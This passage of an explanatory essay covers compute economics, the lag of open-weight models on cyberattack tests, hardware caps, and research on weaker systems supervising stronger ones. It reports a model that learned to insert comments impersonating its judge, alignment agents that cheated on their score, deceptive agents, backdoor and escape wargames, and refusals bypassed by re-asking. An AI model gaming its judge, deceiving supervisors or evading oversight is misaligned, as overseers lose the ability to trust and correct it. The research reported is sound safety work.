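A more radical claim is that the leader's advantage will shrink even if it keeps increasing its spending. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Both start with the same budget, but the leader's grows about 3.6-fold a year. Hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and software multiplies the value of each operation by 2.8. The loss follows a Chinchilla-style curve:

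loss = 1070 × C^-0.155 + 1.7

C is effective compute and 1.7 is the floor. With the paper's starting rate of 10^17 operations per dollar, $1,000 buys 10^20 FLOP, and the formula gives these results:

| Year | Leader's budget | Meek model's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | about $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | about $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
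| 10 | about $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | about $200 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then closes, even though the leader is spending hundreds of thousands of times as much by year 10. The leader has almost no reducible loss left, while the low-budget model keeps improving with better hardware and software. If small changes in loss mean small changes in ability, almost anyone will eventually be able to train a model nearly as good as the best.

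Gundlach and his co-authors think governments may therefore have only a limited "governance window" in which a few large developers are far ahead of everyone else. During that time, regulators can concentrate on those developers, and trusted organisations can work out how to handle powerful models before they become common, but a small group can also accumulate power. Someone who worries about that group's lead should want the window to close soon, unlike someone who worries about how capable widely available models will become.

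Whether the gap in ability closes depends on how ability relates to loss. In year 10 the difference in loss is only 0.09, but the meek model's reducible loss is about seven times the leader's, and by year 15 it is about nineteen times. If success at long tasks depends on the ratio between error rates, the leader's advantage keeps growing. The paper includes a version of this problem, in which the leader keeps its advantage for longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row.

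The choice of scale also matters. On the benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so with the same software, a hundredfold increase in compute always adds about 0.77 points, or roughly three-quarters of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On this scale, a leader whose budget kept growing faster than everyone else's would pull further ahead. Over a few orders of magnitude, a logarithm and a power law with a small exponent look much alike, so we may not be able to determine from the available data which of these futures to expect.

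Another weakness is the assumption that software helps both developers equally, when large runs seem to gain more. If the meek developer's software improved only 1.57-fold a year, as in Patel and Han's small runs, the difference in loss after ten years would be 0.24 instead of 0.09. The gap would still close eventually, because both losses approach the same floor, but a regulator may care a great deal about the extra years.

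The floor is a property of predicting human text. Gundlach and his co-authors acknowledge that a leader could escape it by training AI on problems that models generate, or in other ways that teach it skills people don't have. They also warn that tiny differences in loss can matter greatly in competitive settings, where each side looks for situations the other handles badly. Their conclusion therefore seems most plausible for absolute dangers that require only known skills, and least plausible for a contest between two AI systems.

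The data are mixed on whether cheaper models are catching up with the best ones. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to run, the best has been catching up with the best model at any price. But with model size as a rough guide to training budgets, the gap appears constant or growing.

### How far behind are the open models?

People can also get a capability without training a model. When a developer releases a model's weights (its parameters), anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Epoch AI measured how far these open-weight models lagged behind the best available models from January to late May 2026. For each day, it found the last date on which the best available model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025.

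That test favors the open models. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. The six-month figure is therefore probably the better guide. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, compares public and private tests and suggests that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. A plausible reason, suggested by Epoch AI, is that open developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests.

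This lag is weak evidence about the meek-models result, because the leading open models were not trained on small budgets. Training Kimi K2.5 took tens of thousands of times more compute than the 10^20 FLOP in the $1,000 example. People with small budgets can get closer to the frontier by running existing models than by training their own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer GPU match frontier performance within a year.

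The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) directly tested open and closed models on computer attacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

The range comes from two kinds of test. AISI used 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, on these tasks. AISI also set up simulated company networks, including one that required 32 successive steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of them and the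 networks had no active defenders.

The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Anthropic model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't withdraw it or block its misuse.

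The gap may have widened since then. AISI cautioned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. In a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October Epoch AI estimated the lag for computer attacks at six to seven months.

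If these capabilities are dangerous in themselves, defenders have half a year to prepare. That is much shorter than the four years in the cost example, because users of a released model don't have to pay to train it. In another finding from October 2026 on Epoch AI's list, the open model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

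The same figures are less alarming to someone who worries about one developer getting far ahead, because a stable lag of six months means that no closed developer has pulled years ahead of everyone else. Limits on training hardware that slowed the open developers would give defenders more time, but would also increase the leaders' advantage.

### Limiting the hardware itself

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) of MIRI cites proposals for compute thresholds above which governments would monitor or potentially ban training runs. Barnett then considers two kinds of cap. A cap on operations might allow each developer 10^21 FLOP a month, which special circuits on the chips could count. A cap on hardware might limit each developer to 5,000 trillion operations a second, or about five of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Governments could enforce this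 second cap with a central register of chips and a way to check each chip's location.

A worldwide cap on hardware would reduce leads that come from owning more chips. It wouldn't affect leads that come from secret methods, which would matter more if everyone had the same hardware. Export controls, by contrast, hold back particular countries and so preserve the leader's advantage. Someone who fears a single dominant system could therefore support a worldwide cap and oppose export controls, while someone who trusts the current leader could take the opposite position.

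If AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, a cap on hardware works only while reaching that level takes more compute than the cap allows, and better software keeps reducing the compute needed. Eight H100s running for a year at 40% of full speed perform about 10^23 FLOP. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. Software would have to become a thousand times more efficient before those eight GPUs could train an equally capable model within a year. That would take 6.3 years if efficiency tripled every year, 3.9 years if it grew sixfold every year, or 1.7 years if it grew 60-fold every year.

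These times would be longer if the cap also slowed research into better software. To estimate how much it might, Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the compute and hardware used for the experiments in the original paper. About half needed no more than eight H100s, and about half needed no more operations than it took to train GPT-2. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow software progress dramatically.

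The Transformer, the most valuable innovation, could have been developed under either cap. The experiments in "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced it, ran on eight GPUs of a 2016 design, with about a hundredth of the speed of eight H100s, and took only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. But counting inventions probably understates the effect of a cap. The Transformer's advantage grows with compute, so developers limited to a few GPUs would have had the invention without most of its benefits. The count can also overstate the effect. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many GPUs, required hardware equivalent to about fifty H100s, but a developer with only eight would have little use for it.

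Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to confirm that an idea works at scale, so they understate how much compute research used. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would probably use their compute more carefully and look for methods suited to small machines. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, so a cap could slow research more in the future than it would have in the past.

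If a cap halved the pace of software progress, so that a threefold improvement took two years, the 6.3 years in the example would become 12.6. People could use this substantial delay to strengthen defences that don't depend on who has the better AI. Pilz and his co-authors suggest controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. For capabilities that no defence can handle, they think governments may have to suspend some areas of research.

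Enforcement would get harder as the cap tightened. Large data centres are hard to hide, but eight H100s fit in a single server.

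## Can less capable systems and people supervise more capable ones?

Limits on hardware can delay the most capable systems, but people will eventually have to supervise them. Developers now do much of their supervision by asking people to rate a model's answers, then training the model to give answers that score well. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which people couldn't reliably check for safety.

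Supervisors often have to judge work they couldn't have produced. This is possible because checking work is often easier than producing it. For example, a reader can follow a proof they couldn't have found. But as the capability gap widens, supervisors can check less of the work.

People's abilities hardly change from year to year, so any rise in an AI's ability widens its lead over a human supervisor by about the same amount. For human supervision, the AI's absolute level and its lead over the supervisor are therefore practically the same problem. A smaller AI used as a supervisor can itself improve, so the larger AI's lead need not grow as its ability rises. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes scalable oversight as designing ways for a weaker system to reliably supervise a stronger one. Research in this area often uses small models as stand-ins for people.

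### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested how much a large model can learn from a small one. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

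gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The students nearly always beat their teachers. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model already has much of the relevant knowledge from pre-training, so the labels only need to bring it out. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a GPT-2-level teacher. This rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. But on the task closest to real supervision, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

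The effect of a wider gap between teacher and student depended on the task. Larger students recovered a larger share on the language tasks but a smaller one on chess puzzles, where they recovered almost nothing with the smallest teachers. Students far ahead of their teachers also tended to improve early in training and then get worse as they learned the teachers' mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, likewise finds that too much training on weak labels is harmful, and that the quality of the weak model is one of the main limits.

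People may be worse at supervising superhuman AI than these experiments suggest. GPT-4's training data probably included human discussions of many of the test tasks, but nobody will have written about abilities that no person has. Future models will also be very good at predicting what people say, so they could more easily copy human mistakes.

Later researchers recovered more of the gap by discarding bad labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal activity whether each label was correct, and kept only the labels it rated most likely to be correct. In one test of general knowledge, the teacher scored 53%. A student with over twenty times as many parameters scored 86.0% when trained on unfiltered labels, 87.1% when trained on filtered labels and 87.0% when trained on correct answers. The method did not close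 the gap for some models. One student solved 41.5% of chess puzzles when trained on filtered labels, compared with 54.5% when trained on correct answers.

The filter must also be trained on some problems with known answers. These can be easier than the target problems, since a filter trained on ordinary mathematics problems worked on harder ones. But it transferred poorly to tasks of a different form, so people couldn't assume that a filter trained on work they can check would also work on a new kind of task they can't check. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) adds that good average accuracy can hide cases where the strong model is confidently wrong in the weak model's blind spots.

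AI can also do some of this research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent a week on four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude then raised this to 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then disappeared in production. Anthropic also reports that the agents found unexpected ways to cheat on the score. The agents improved so quickly because a computer could grade every attempt, which won't be possible for work that nobody knows how to grade.

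### When a model learns to fool its judge

Training can make a supervisor less reliable, because a model rewarded for a judge's approval gradually learns what the judge wrongly approves of. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as its judge. They knew the right answers but didn't use them in training.

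The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and it was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the cheating developed faster.

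They then added a critic, played by the same model, that earned reward by convincing the judge the solution was wrong. This kept the judge's performance steady and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with an answer checker instead of a judge reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the checker. This kind of debate lets the supervisor benefit from the stronger model's abilities. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Mathematics is also an easy case, since every problem has a definite answer.

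It isn't clear that the gap between a judge and the model it supervises determines how badly the judge does. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems with various judges. In one pairing, the judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as the model, and in another 4.9 times. The judge with the larger lead reached Wang's main threshold for being fooled 3.5 times sooner, although it should have held out at least as long if the lead were what mattered. It was the smaller judge, at 3 billion parameters against 7 billion, and slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

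Across twelve pairings, judges that started out better at the task were fooled less. Even the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that was correct until its last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. Wang's results suggest that a supervisor's absolute ability matters as well as its ability relative to the model's. But twelve pairings are too few to separate the two, and only one judge was smaller than the model it judged. That judge solved the problems about as well as the model did, so the experiment doesn't show how a clearly weaker supervisor would do.

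*FormalJudge* (2026) covers wider gaps. It pairs judges of four sizes, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, with agents of the same four sizes that sometimes deceive. Ordinary judges became less accurate as the agents grew. In the paper's proposed method, the judge extracts only simple facts, and a logic program works out what follows from them. With this method, the smallest judge did much better on the largest agents than any ordinary judge. This is a promising way to get more from a weak supervisor, but only where people can write down precisely what counts as a violation.

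### How success falls with the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put numbers on the gap by treating supervision as a game with Elo ratings, as in chess. One model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. If the first has rating E_H in the game and the second has E_G, the supervisor wins with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

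They had models play four games against one another and compared each model's rating in the game with its general rating, which comes from people's votes on chatbot answers. From the fitted lines, they projected how often a supervisor would win if the other model's general rating were 400 points higher:

| Game | Supervisor's task | Projected success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
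| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate appears to work best, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The other figures are low, though games in which models play assigned roles are a rough guide to real supervision.

The games differ in who benefits from greater general ability. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were not much harder to judge. In the code game, attackers' performance rose faster with general ability than inspectors' did, mainly because stronger models planted more flaws that worked, not because their flaws were harder to spot.

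The slopes matter even if the gap in general ability stays constant. If attacker and inspector both gain 400 points of general ability, the inspector does worse against the attacker in the code game and better in the other three. An AI supervisor can therefore get worse at supervising some tasks even if its general ability rises as fast as that of the AI it supervises. People can't raise their own general ability at all, so they depend on tasks that don't get harder to supervise as the AI improves.

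### Supervising in steps

One proposal is to avoid wide gaps by having people supervise an AI slightly more capable than they are, then use its help to supervise a better one, and so on. *Confirmation bias* describes an early version from 2018 called recursive reward modelling. In this method, models trained to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and increasingly capable models help train increasingly powerful AI.

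Small experiments give this some support. Burns and colleagues improved their chess results by putting two models of intermediate size between the teacher and the final student. The same approach helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on predicting people's preferences. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a chain of chess models, each learning from the one before. The last model solved 48.2% of test puzzles, compared with 44.1% for a model of the same size trained directly by the smallest teacher.

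The danger is that errors build up, as they do in any long task. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. At 95% per step, a chain of ten steps succeeds only about 60% of the time.

Smaller steps are easier, however, so adding steps also raises p. Suppose an AI has to cross a gap of 800 points, and a supervisor has a 400-point advantage over a system of equal ability because its side of the game is easier. If ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability, the formula used by Engels and colleagues gives:

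| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |
| 16 | 50 | 88% | 13% |

Four steps are much better than one, but sixteen are worse than four. This supervisor succeeds only 91% of the time even against an equal, so beyond some point each extra step adds more risk than it removes. If the supervisor had no advantage over an equal, a single step would be best but would succeed only 1% of the time.

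The steps in a real chain won't be independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how far models' mistakes overlap, and finds that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Shared mistakes don't necessarily make a chain less likely to succeed than p^n, because steps that fail together also succeed together. But they make the obvious remedy, having several supervisors check every step, less effective. Three checkers that each miss 10% of problems will all miss the same problem only 0.1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if their blind spots are identical.

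### What each route leaves to learn from

Supervising in steps requires systems of intermediate ability, which scaling up tends to produce. Burns and colleagues could vary the gap between the supervising and supervised models so widely because OpenAI had a family of models with the same general design and training text, spanning seven orders of magnitude of training compute. Researchers can use such a family to measure how supervision changes with size and estimate what will happen at the next size. Somebody also has to buy and install the chips for that next size, so supervisors have some warning.

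A large software gain on fixed hardware may provide neither. Suppose a new training method is worth a hundredfold increase in compute, and a developer immediately uses it on its whole cluster. The new system then has a hundred times the effective compute of the old one, with no intermediate systems. If that jump produced the 800-point gap in the example, supervision would have a 9% chance of success instead of 33%. The existing smaller models were trained with the old method, so what researchers learned from them may not apply to a system that learns differently.

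A developer can run the new software at small scale first. If the full training run takes 10^26 FLOP, runs of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP would together add only about 1% to the compute. If the new software is a hundred times more compute-efficient at every scale, the 10^24 FLOP run would roughly match the old system. A run of 10^25 FLOP would add another 10% to the compute and produce a system between the old and the new. A developer on fixed hardware therefore doesn't have to skip the intermediate systems, and a developer that scales up can also skip them by going straight to a much larger run.

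This reply is weaker for innovations that work only at large scale. The small versions would understate what the full system can do, so the last step would be larger than it looked. Even a faithful small version can't show how a larger one will behave on tasks that only the larger one can do.

Testing also takes time, which may be scarce if software progress becomes very fast. Engels and colleagues point out that if each new generation brings the same risk of losing control, the chance of having kept control falls exponentially. At a 1% risk per generation, that chance halves after 69 generations. With a new generation every four months, this takes 23 years, but if progress were ten times as fast, it would take just over two years.

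AI could also speed up supervision. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets, and concludes that automating the research could widen or narrow it. People would have to delegate most of the work. If a company with 5,000 employees ran the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, each employee would be responsible for 4,000 of them.
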